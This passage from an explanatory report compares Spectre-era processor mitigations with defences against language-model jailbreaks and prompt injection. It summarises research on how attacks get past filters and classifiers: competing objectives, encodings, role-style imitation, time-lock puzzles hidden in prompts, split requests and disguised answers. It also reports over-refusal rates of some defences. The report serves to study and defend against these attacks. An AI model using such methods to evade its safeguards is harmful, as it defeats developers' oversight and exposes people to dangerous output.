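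These results show fairly clearly that the fixes for Meltdown slow down only the old chips, while the fixes for Spectre slow down the new ones too. The lasting slowdown is not necessarily large, and someone who mostly runs heavy calculations would not notice the slowdown from either fix.

Behrens was cautiously optimistic because the flaws found since 2018 had either been quickly fixed in new hardware or could be patched in software with little slowdown. After Retbleed, later in 2022, Intel turned to IBRS, which operating system developers had earlier rejected as too slow. Browsers may also need more mitigations. In September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* on Branch Target Reuse, a new attack on the compilers that browsers and other software use to translate programs while they run.

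In measurements, the 2025 patches for Branch Privilege Injection slowed processors less than the 2018 patches did. HotHardware reports that the ETH Zurich team measured a slowdown of up to 2.7 per cent from Intel's microcode update on an Alder Lake processor. According to the security news site CyberInsider, that figure came from lmbench, another set of small operating-system tests. The team also tried software alternatives, which caused slowdowns ranging from 1.6 per cent on Coffee Lake Refresh to 8.3 per cent on Rocket Lake with retpoline brought back.

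Intel reported no slowdown beyond normal variation on standard benchmarks, and called small tests of this kind artificial because they make operating-system calls back to back. Both results can be right, because a test that does almost nothing except cross the boundary a patch protects will show the patch's largest slowdown. The same applies to the 30 per cent slowdown on LEBench.

New mitigations can also slow a chip after people have bought it. When the hardware site Phoronix retested Intel's Meteor Lake two years after its launch in December 2023, the processor averaged 93 per cent of its original performance across the site's benchmarks. Phoronix's *The Surprising Spectre BHI Mitigation Performance Impact On Meteor Lake* gives the patches for Branch History Injection, released after the launch, as one possible explanation. Other software also changed over those two years, so the whole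 7 per cent loss can't be attributed to the patches.

### Switching off speculation or core sharing

A processor without speculative execution is not vulnerable to Spectre, and designers of small embedded chips and dedicated security hardware often accept the resulting loss of speed. On general-purpose computers, the closest software equivalent is to put a barrier after every instruction that reads memory, so that the processor has to wait for the data. Phoronix tested this as a defence against LVI, a later relative of Meltdown, and called the slowdown "quite crippling" in *The Brutal Performance Impact From Mitigating The LVI Vulnerability*.

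Switching off even one kind of speculation can slow programs considerably. Processors often read from memory before determining whether an earlier instruction will change what is stored there. An attack called Speculative Store Bypass exploits this, and the only available defence is a mode that disables these early reads. Behrens forced the mode on for the PARSEC programs, which the default patches had barely slowed, and found a slowdown of up to 34 per cent on the worst-affected processor. The slowdown tended to be greater on newer chips. Intel has reserved a marker for future processors that are immune, but Behrens knew of none that used it.

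Linux developers therefore leave this kind of speculation on unless a program asks for protection. Until January 2022, they protected every program that used a certain sandboxing feature, including Firefox, by default. Part of the browser slowdown in the table became avoidable because the developers accepted more of the risk, with the hardware unchanged.

Linux's developers made a similar choice about hyperthreading, Intel's name for a feature of many processors that lets two programs run on one core at the same time. The two programs share internal buffers, so on some chips one can spy on the other while both are running, even if the buffers are cleared between programs. Turning hyperthreading off would prevent this, but the developers left it on by default even on vulnerable processors because they judged the risk acceptable given how much speed would be lost.

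Cloud companies have more reason to worry, since their customers are strangers who share machines. In *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (2022), a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, the speakers said that complete protection against attacks between virtual machines would require clearing several buffers very frequently and halting the neighbouring cores. They called the overhead "unacceptable" in realistic conditions and argued for changing how Linux isolates memory instead.

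Behrens and his colleagues at MIT had built an experimental operating system, Ward, with a related aim. Ward handles many requests with only one program's data in the kernel's memory map, and adds other programs' data only when necessary. Attacks cannot steal the other data while it is unmapped, so Ward can skip many of the patches that slow the system down. This removed up to half of the patches' overhead on older processors. The design explicitly assumes that the hardware cannot speculatively access memory that is absent from both the current map and earlier ones.

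### Chips that guess but delay risky operations

Several research designs let the processor read data on a guess but delay any step that would leave a trace of that data until it has confirmed the guess. In the coffee shop, the barista could start the regular customer's drink but would not write the name on the cup until the customer had ordered.

The simplest design, Non-Speculative Data Access (NDA), lets the processor fetch data on a guess but not pass it to any other instruction until the guess proves right. Speculative Taint Tracking (STT) is more permissive. It marks the fetched data and anything calculated from it as tainted, but lets the processor use tainted data for harmless operations such as addition. An instruction has to wait only if its visible effects depend on tainted data. The usual example is a second memory read, because the address it reads from shows up in the cache.

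Either design would come close to a class fix. A patch such as retpoline protects one kind of prediction, but these rules apply no matter which predictor the attacker has trained or which trace they hope to measure. However, the rules protect only data that the processor fetched while guessing, not secrets already in its registers.

Researchers had tested the designs mostly in simulators and estimated that they would reduce the number of instructions a processor completes per clock cycle by about 8 to 11 per cent. *ShadowBinding* (Kvalsvik and Själander, 2025) implemented both as detailed circuit designs in BOOM, an open-source processor. In those tests, STT reduced instructions per cycle by 15.5 to 18.1 per cent, depending on the version.

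The simulators had also left out the length of the clock cycle. In the original version of STT, the processor has a single cycle to work out the taint of every instruction it is handling, and each result may depend on the one before. A faster processor handles more instructions at once, which makes this chain of calculations longer, so the clock has to run more slowly. Kvalsvik devised a second version that works out the taint later, one instruction at a time.

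| Design | Total slowdown on the fastest BOOM configuration, SPEC CPU2017 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| STT, original version | 34.5% |
| STT, later tainting | 26.8% |
| NDA | 21.5% |

NDA, which researchers had considered the weaker competitor, performed better because its circuits are simpler and allow a faster clock. BOOM is much slower than a commercial chip, and the losses grew as the core got faster. For a core like Intel's Redwood Cove, the paper's more cautious projection is a slowdown of 33.7 per cent with NDA and up to 46.6 per cent with STT. Those projections extrapolate far from results on one research processor, and better circuits might reduce the slowdowns.

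Any chip maker would find it hard to sell a processor that runs everything a fifth slower when the patches barely slow most programs. The gap is narrower for browsers, which already lose 15 to 25 per cent of their performance to mitigations that leave the cause in place. Spectre therefore looks removable, but with a slowdown that makers of general-purpose chips have so far been unwilling to accept.

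### A proof covering three kinds of Spectre

Baumann, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Triosecuris*, designed a defence against Spectre v1, Spectre v2 and attacks on the list of return addresses. A compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions, could add the defence to any program. They proved that it works under stated assumptions.

Before an indirect call, the program stores the intended address, and the code at the destination compares it with its own. The two differ only if the processor has mispredicted the target and jumped to the wrong place, in which case the program sets a warning flag. While the flag is set, the program zeroes any value that might leave a trace, so an attacker who times the cache learns nothing. A similar check covers returns.

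The scheme would fail if an attacker could make the processor jump to just past the check. It therefore relies on an Intel feature called CET, which allows indirect calls to land only at marked entry points. Intel introduced CET to defend against a different kind of attack, but has since confirmed that some current processors also enforce this restriction during speculation.

Baumann and colleagues proved that a protected program running with speculation leaks no more than the original program does without speculation. They wrote the proof in Rocq, software that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The guarantee covers only leaks added by speculation, so a program that leaks a password through its running time even without speculation will still leak it.

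The proof assumes an idealised version of CET. It also assumes that the operating system refills the list of return addresses when it switches between programs, and that the processor never predicts returns as it predicts indirect branches. Retbleed exploited processors that do predict returns this way, and a setting on newer Intel chips turns that behaviour off. A real chip could violate these assumptions without anyone noticing.

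So far the defence exists only for small model languages and a simple model machine. Nobody has built it into a working compiler or measured how much it would slow programs down, so it can't yet be compared with the 21.5 per cent for NDA. The proof shows that software and hardware together can block three variants at once on a machine that behaves like the model.

### Checking isolation against a model of leakage

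Most checks of a new mitigation are much weaker than a proof. Engineers usually confirm that a demonstration attack has stopped working, or reason about the patch on paper, according to *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025).

Behrens's own experiments show how the first method can mislead. On three Intel chips with eIBRS, he trained the branch predictor from an ordinary program and tried to steer the kernel, but the protection blocked every attempt. Three years later, Branch Privilege Injection got past eIBRS by exploiting a delay that his test was not designed to catch. On AMD's Zen 3, he could not steer the predictor even with protection off, but he suspected a gap in his method and did not declare the chip immune.

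Oleksenko and colleagues, at Microsoft, ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, extended Revizor, an open-source program that looks for unexpected leaks in processors. Their tool can search for leaks without starting from an existing attack. A tester chooses the parties that should be isolated, such as two virtual machines, and states what each may learn about the other. Under the strictest rule, an attacker may learn nothing about the victim's data. A looser rule allows the attacker to see which memory addresses the victim uses.

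The tool then generates random programs for the parties, along with the instructions that switch between them and any mitigation under test. It runs each program repeatedly with different data and records which parts of the cache change. If two runs differ only in the victim's private data, the attacker's view should be the same in both under the strict rule. A consistent difference means the boundary leaks, and the tool can detect the leak without anyone knowing its cause.

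The team spent 88 machine-days testing three Intel and three AMD processors and found four new leaks in the isolation that software relied on. One exposed one virtual machine's cached memory to another, and a second exposed the kernel's recently stored values to ordinary programs. In the other two, AMD chips speculated on certain instructions that only the operating system may use. AMD issued four vulnerability identifiers and published advice on mitigations. The researchers had reported the leaks in June 2024, but an embargo held back the conference paper until May 2026, according to Oleksenko and colleagues' page at Microsoft.

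The tool also rediscovered Meltdown, Foreshadow and every other known type of leak that could appear in the set-up, and it raised only two false alarms during the campaign. A boundary that passes this testing therefore deserves more confidence than one that has only survived an old attack. Random testing can still miss leaks, especially those that the set-up excludes. Revizor turns interrupts off during measurements to reduce noise, so such a test could not have revealed Interrupt Injection.

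A written model of leakage lets engineers ask whether a patch stops every leak it should, including by routes nobody has thought of, rather than only whether it stops a list of past attacks. It also makes assumptions easier for critics to find. Trujillo and Yan described the assumption they broke, that nothing could disturb the predictor between cleaning and use, as critical "yet implicit". If the designers had written it down, someone might have asked about interrupts years earlier.

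Such a model is possible for processors because the rule is simple to state: what an attacker can observe must not depend on the victim's secrets. A comparable rule for jailbreaks would be harder to write because whether an answer counts as a leak can depend on who is asking.

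## Theoretical arguments that jailbreaks cannot be fully prevented

Spectre has lasted because chip makers want to keep the prediction that causes it. Several researchers similarly argue that the abilities that make a language model useful also let jailbreaks work, so a developer cannot remove the weakness without making the model worse. Some versions of this argument rest on experiments and others on mathematical proof, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

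### Two causes proposed in 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), one of the first systematic explanations of why jailbreaks work, proposes two causes. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can make these aims conflict by wording a request so that refusing it would mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless. The model sometimes answers as a result.

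The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. It may therefore understand an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse harmful requests written in it. The bookshop's chatbot had the same problem because it could write birthday verses, which the shop's filter did not cover.

Wei and colleagues tried about 30 attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' safety testing. Every request succeeded with at least one method on each model. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three best methods succeeded 96 per cent of the time with GPT-4 and 99 per cent with Claude. To check their explanation, they altered the part of an attack meant to create the conflict. On GPT-4, this cut one attack's success rate from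 25 per cent to zero and another's from 22 to 6 per cent.

Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. The model also refused a harmless request presented as role-play. The training did not remove the underlying cause of jailbreaks, and other kinds of attack still worked.

Larger models did not solve the problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and smaller model than GPT-4, could not understand requests written in one common encoding, so attacks using that encoding failed. GPT-4 understood such requests and answered some of the harmful ones. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity.

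Those models are long out of date, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The two causes were also hypotheses, and the researchers could test them only from outside because the developers kept the models' inner workings private. Neither cause is obviously permanent. Developers could extend safety training to cover more of a model's abilities, and Wei and colleagues suggested building human values into training from the start. Their account explains why patching one variant leaves others open, but it does not prove that jailbreaks can never be fully prevented.

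### Suppressed abilities and what it would cost to remove them

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes safety training as changing the probabilities of a model's possible outputs without reducing any of them to zero. That alone doesn't show that jailbreaks are unpreventable in practice, because a nonzero probability can still be too small for any attacker to exploit. The team also measured the rate of harmful outputs from several models behind filters. The rate fell as the filters used more computation, then levelled off above zero. However, the team identified harmful outputs by keywords, which can misclassify refusals as harmful answers, so scoring errors may account for part of the remaining rate.

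In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) argue in more detail that removing the weakness would make a model less useful. A model converts a prompt into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Moving the point in some directions changes the model's estimate of how harmful the request is, but moving it in others does not. If a model's refusals depended only on this estimate, moving the point in these other directions would never turn a refusal into an answer. Chen and colleagues use the term "refusal-escape directions" for those that turn a refusal into an answer without changing the estimate.

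Chen and colleagues trace these directions to particular operations in the standard design of a language model. Training cannot directly adjust how some of those operations contribute to the problem. Other, more flexible parts of the model would have to cancel out their effects, but the model also needs those parts to answer harmless requests well. The researchers therefore derive a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

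The trade-off depends on assumptions about how a model represents harm, and a direction in this mathematical space need not correspond to any text a person could type. The result gives a possible reason why jailbreaks persist, but the proof does not show how much usefulness a developer would have to give up to make a model safer, or that the loss would be noticeable.

Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, reviewed the jailbreak report that led to Fable 5's suspension and concluded that the requests in it were defensive. She wrote that the ability they drew on "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her argument is strong for tasks where attackers and defenders need the same help, but weaker for requests such as instructions for producing a nerve agent, which very few people need for a legitimate purpose.

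### Judging a text's source by its style

A deployed model receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages, fetched web pages and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text. Labels mark the source, or role, of each part, and developers train the model to give some roles more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source of a text more by its style than by its label, which the paper calls role confusion.

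To measure it, they placed the same passages of web text under each of five role labels and recorded the model's internal activity. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from that activity. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels.

The team then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the model's own reasoning scored an average of 85 per cent as reasoning. It scored 83 per cent without labels, and 85 per cent when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's words. The style alone produced the same internal signal as the label, even when the label conflicted with it. In a broader test on four models, text that sounded like a user still scored 76 to 88 per cent as user text when it was labelled as tool output.

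Attackers can write in the style of a more trusted source to gain that source's authority. An attack based on this succeeded about 60 per cent of the time across six models that blocked nearly all standard jailbreaks. When the researchers had another model remove the style from the attack text but keep its argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. They also made 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, a model that can use tools such as a web browser. The attempts that caused the least role confusion succeeded 2 per cent of the time, and those that caused the most succeeded 70 per cent.

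Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly work by recognising attacks seen in training. More such training can help, but it also leads the model to treat legitimate text as suspect. For example, a model trained to discount anything resembling its own reasoning must also discount its real reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful.

In one respect, role confusion is more like Meltdown than Spectre. The developer has set a boundary that the model fails to enforce, much as the affected processors failed to enforce their permission rules in time. Nobody wants a model to mistake text on a web page for its user's words, so a true fix would not remove a useful feature. But chip makers knew which check to add, whereas Ye and colleagues leave open how to train a model to keep roles apart. Their probes could help developers tell whether a new defence has changed how the model perceives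 roles or has only taught it to recognise another attack pattern.

The probe experiments covered four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and larger models might behave differently. Role confusion also explains only some jailbreaks. It does not explain those in which a user disguises the purpose of a request without imitating anyone else.

### When a perfect filter can exist

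If a model does not refuse reliably, its developer can add a filter. A perfect filter would block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any text, such a filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide for every possible text whether it is forbidden.

A filter can enforce a ban on certain phrases without blocking any permitted text. It cannot do the same for a ban on programs that do damage when run, because no algorithm can work out what every possible program will do. Any filter that blocks all the damaging programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) derives related limits from Gödel's theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

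These results concern whether a safeguard can be perfect, and a practical one doesn't need to be. A filter that makes infinitely many errors can still make them very rarely on the texts people actually submit, and Amer and colleagues point out that their proof sets no minimum error rate. Real outputs also have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many possible texts, and a perfect filter for them exists in principle, even if it is only an impossibly long list. Whether a good enough filter would be practical to run remains an open question.

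### A theorem about filters with less computing power

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) use tools from cryptography to address that question in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. They start with a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the model. While building the filter, its designers can query the model but cannot see its internal workings. The filter must let nearly all innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. It must also run much faster than the model. Commercial filters usually do, because a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive.

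The proof hides a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In a small example, the solver starts with 3, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by 77, and repeats with the result. Ten rounds give 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4.

The person who set the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 times 11 and can take a shortcut. Subtracting one from each factor and multiplying the results gives 60. Squaring 3 ten times is the same as raising it to the power of 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. The setter therefore only needs to raise 3 to the power of 4, which gives 81, and divide by 77 to get the remainder, 4. In a real puzzle, the number is so large that nobody else can find its factors, so everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help. The theorem assumes that puzzles like this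 exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved.

An obvious puzzle in a prompt would look suspicious, so Ball and colleagues disguise it. A language model uses random numbers to help choose its words. Ball and colleagues replace those numbers with a scrambled puzzle and an encrypted request, so the resulting prompt reads like any other. They construct a model that recovers the numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter would have to do the same work to detect anything unusual, and it does not have enough time.

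Ball and colleagues proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that an attacker can prompt in this way. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The result depends on the gap in computing power, because a filter with as much time as the model could also solve the puzzle. They conclude that developers must use as much computing power for filtering as for the model, and that filters need access to the model's internals.

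Ball and colleagues' second result covers output filters, which read both the prompt and the answer. Here the filter may run for longer than the model, but they assume that an answer's harm emerges only from its consequences, which would take far more computation to work out than the filter can do. Under that condition, a model can give harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon seem closer to that case.

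### What the filtering theorem leaves open

Both results show that models with this weakness exist, but not that any deployed model has it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) acknowledged in its first version that the model it constructed might behave in a contrived way, but replied that vulnerabilities which once looked artificial have led to real losses, including the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The later version adds that a filter imposed by an outside body, such as a regulator, should work for every model, so a single counterexample matters.

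Attackers can exploit the same gap with much simpler methods. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues disguised requests with a cipher that several commercial models could decode but their filters could not. In a small experiment, Ball and colleagues found that 34 per cent of a set of jailbreak prompts got past the filter Llama Guard 2, and that simple encodings raised this to as much as 88 per cent. These experiments confirm that a weak filter can miss requests that a stronger model can decode. They do not demonstrate the unavoidable failure that the theorem describes, because a developer can train a filter to decode a known cipher.

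The headline in Quanta Magazine is therefore broader than the proof. The theorem does not specify how much skill, time or money an attacker would need to break a particular product. It would still hold if a developer made every jailbreak take months of expert work.

The theorem also does not show that several layers of defence must fail together. In the proof about input filters, the model answers the hidden request in plain language, so an output filter that recognised the answer could still block it. The theorem covers only filters that examine text, not detectors that read a model's internal activity. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues for such detectors on the grounds that external filters miss this information. A time-lock puzzle only delays whoever is trying to solve it, so offline monitoring, which can take longer than the model did, could still solve it. Attackers may find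 ways around each of these layers, but establishing that requires experiments on real classifiers.

### Why developers could fix SQL injection

Software developers have contained one serious class of flaw, SQL injection, by redesigning how programs handle input. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a library's website inserts the title a visitor types into an SQL command that searches the catalogue. An attacker can type text that the database runs as an additional command, perhaps one that reveals every borrower's address.

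Blocking suspicious phrases would leave the website open to phrases nobody had thought of. The lasting solution was the parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database treats that text only as a title to look up, whatever it contains. This is a class fix, and the catalogue search works as well as before, but the fix took years to spread. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them, and are now rare.

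In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in material that a model will process for someone else. For example, a job applicant might hide a command in a CV to make a recruiter's system approve it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against relying on the resemblance between the two attacks. A database handles commands and data differently, David C explains, so engineers could enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Developers can mark some of that text as data or train the model to give it less authority, but they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

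David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. His argument is based on how models work and is not a proof, though Ye and colleagues' finding that style can override labels supports it. He recommends designing systems on the assumption that someone will eventually mislead the model. For example, while a model is reading a stranger's email, it should have no more power than the stranger would have.

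Only part of the argument applies to jailbreaks, because the person attempting one is often the user, whose message the model is supposed to treat as an instruction. Perfectly separating instructions from data would stop the hidden command in the CV, but it would not determine whether the model should grant a user's request. Similarly, a parameterised query does not stop a librarian with valid access from looking up an address for a bad reason. The comparison fits best when a jailbreak imitates a more trusted source, such as the developer.

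Limiting what a model can do protects against some jailbreaks better than others. It works when harm requires a further action, such as sending a file or running a program, because the system can block that action. When the information itself is harmful, there is no further action to block, because the user has the information as soon as the model answers.

### The case for principled design

Some researchers agree that patching has failed but believe that better design could end the cycle of attacks and patches. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, take memory errors as their main precedent. Programs written in C and C++ can accidentally read or write outside the memory meant for a task, and such errors account for about 70 per cent of reported software vulnerabilities. Decades of defences did not stop attackers from exploiting them. Programmers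 can avoid these errors by using a language such as Rust, which checks for them before a program runs, or by proving mathematically that their code is correct.

Williams-King and colleagues see safety training as another attempt to add security to a finished system. They want developers to plan for safety from the beginning, starting with a strict separation between the developer's instructions and the user's input. They also want something other than the model to verify its actions. In one proposal, the model must supply a proof that an action is harmless, and a simple program checks the proof before allowing the action.

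This proposal partly avoids the problem that Ball and colleagues identified. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the checker would not need as much computing power as the model. It also would not have to detect hidden harm, because it would block anything that came without a valid proof. But it would also block many harmless actions if the model could not prove them harmless.

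The proof would also need a precise definition of harm, and Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that human intentions are difficult to formalise. They point instead to methods for estimating an upper limit on the probability of harm, so that the system would act cautiously when that limit was too high. This estimate would still depend on the system's understanding of what people consider harmful.

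High assurance is expensive even for ordinary software. Williams-King and colleagues cite NASA, which spent about $30 million a year to keep a 400,000-line program to roughly one bug per 100,000 lines, compared with 1,500 to 5,000 in typical professional software. Developers cannot simply apply the same methods to a language model, because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line.

Ball and colleagues also challenge a related proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the paper on principled design. He has suggested building a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a guardrail for other systems. The filtering theorem would apply to this guardrail if it were much weaker than the model it monitored. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would still need the untrusted model if the guardrail were equally capable. One possible answer is that a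 system without goals could judge plans well but would be less suited to carrying them out.

Principled design looks most achievable for agents, because a developer can define some forbidden actions exactly. Amer and colleagues proved that a monitor that can check and block every action before it happens can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified list of actions. A company could prevent an agent from sending any file outside the company's network, even if a jailbreak caused the model to attempt it. The guarantee would cover only the actions on the list, and someone would still have to choose them. It would not help with a chatbot whose only action is to answer a question.

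## Experiments on whether a jailbreak defence holds beyond the attacks it was built for

There is no proof that a chatbot that only answers questions is secure against jailbreaks, so developers have to test how well a patch works against attacks other than the one that prompted it. Published defences often do well against variants of known attacks but fail when people adapt their attacks to the defence.

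### Retraining after each new jailbreak

By 2024, attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore asked how quickly a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, rather than trying to build a perfect defence.

The method starts when someone notices a jailbreak that has worked. A language model writes imitations of it that use the same trick to ask for different things. The developer then retrains a safety classifier on the imitations and a set of harmless requests, so that it learns to recognise the trick. The bookshop could have generated hundreds of crossword-clue requests about different novels and trained its filter on them.

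Peng and colleagues tested the method on six attack strategies and three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. After the classifier had seen one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks using those strategies fell by 99.6 per cent on average. Against unfamiliar variants it fell by 93.6 per cent, with only a small increase in refusals of harmless requests. When the team retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3 per cent when it used 1,000 imitations per strategy.

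A simpler method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also worked well against familiar attacks but lost much more of its effectiveness against the variants, a weakness it shared with the bookshop's first filter.

The unfamiliar variants were still versions of the same six strategies, some with an extra layer of disguise. The experiment shows that retraining can block new variants of a known strategy, but it is weak evidence about new techniques. The method also lets the first attack through, because a developer can't imitate a jailbreak before finding one. Peng and colleagues warned that the method might be inadequate where a single harmful answer could do great damage, and that attackers who knew about the retraining might learn to exploit it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) later showed that attackers can corrupt the retraining process itself. According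 to the paper, Anthropic uses this process in its stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how such a classifier performs over time. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and ordered them by date. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels, cut the share it missed from 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent, while it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless requests.

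Weekly retraining worked because the jailbreaks people shared online changed gradually, so the detector could usually recognise a new one by its resemblance to earlier ones. It failed on completely new techniques because when the detector misclassified an attack as harmless, it was then trained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues added a separate monitor, which combines a suspected jailbreak with requests already known to be harmful and checks whether a model answers them. The monitor missed more attacks overall but caught some new ones that the retrained detector had missed. The study assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, so the results would probably be worse against determined attackers.

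Some defences do work against techniques they weren't trained on. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes one that adjusts selected components inside the model. When trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it still rejected an average of 96.4 per cent of attacks across attack families. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training raised this only to 96.6 per cent. The defence let through 97 to 99 per cent of ordinary harmless requests but had an over-refusal rate of 10 to 11 per cent. These averages don't show how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it.

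### Constitutional Classifiers, first generation

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop attacks that no one has used yet. Their training starts from a description of the forbidden subject instead of a collection of past jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a constitution that allows, for example, explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them.

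The team made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also had a model generate new attacks, and added harmless material to teach the classifiers what to let through. Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new examples.

The first generation used two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off.

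Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype guarded by a classifier. To qualify, a single technique had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none of their 113 reports met this threshold. One seemed to at first, but it depended on a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

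Participants extracted some harmful information, although the highest-scoring reports mostly relied on weaknesses in the grading. The prototype was far too strict to sell, because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic.

An improved version, trained only on chemical weapons, was much more usable. Sharma and colleagues tested it on prepared attacks, including some that used techniques absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 86 per cent of the time without classifiers and 4.4 per cent of the time with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7 per cent more computing. Applying the improved method to all four kinds of weapon led to more wrongful refusals, with false positives on about 1.74 per cent of ordinary traffic.

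Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, describes a public test of a protected model that ran for a week in February 2025. Participants tried to get the model to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. In all, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the task.

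Two conditions made the participants' work easier than a real attacker's. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough. A real attacker might have to try out the instructions to learn whether they were correct. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and patched any weakness it found.

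### The second generation and its cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of the first generation of classifiers found two families of attack that got past them. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces and scatters them through harmless material. In the other, the model disguises its answer so that the harm is hard to see without the original request. Both exploited the design's assumption that classifiers could judge a request and its answer separately. Anthropic replaced the request classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request.

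These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49 per cent under one such attack and 32 per cent under another. A jailbreak can therefore succeed and still produce poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that others might weaken the model less.

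The exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more computation than the first-generation pair of classifiers. To reduce this, Anthropic divided the screening into two stages. A probe of the model's internal activity checks every exchange, which adds almost no computation because the probe reads calculations the model has already done. If the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier examines it, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it.

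In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second stage. That rate is acceptable because a false alarm leads only to a closer check by the second stage. The two stages tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone. The theorem about weak filters applies only to filters that read text, so it doesn't cover the probe.

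Cunningham and colleagues compared the final system with the first-generation design and two intermediate versions. They counted a flaw as high-risk if a single technique got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing used by the safeguards, first generation = 100 | High-risk flaws found | Share of real traffic refused |
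|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

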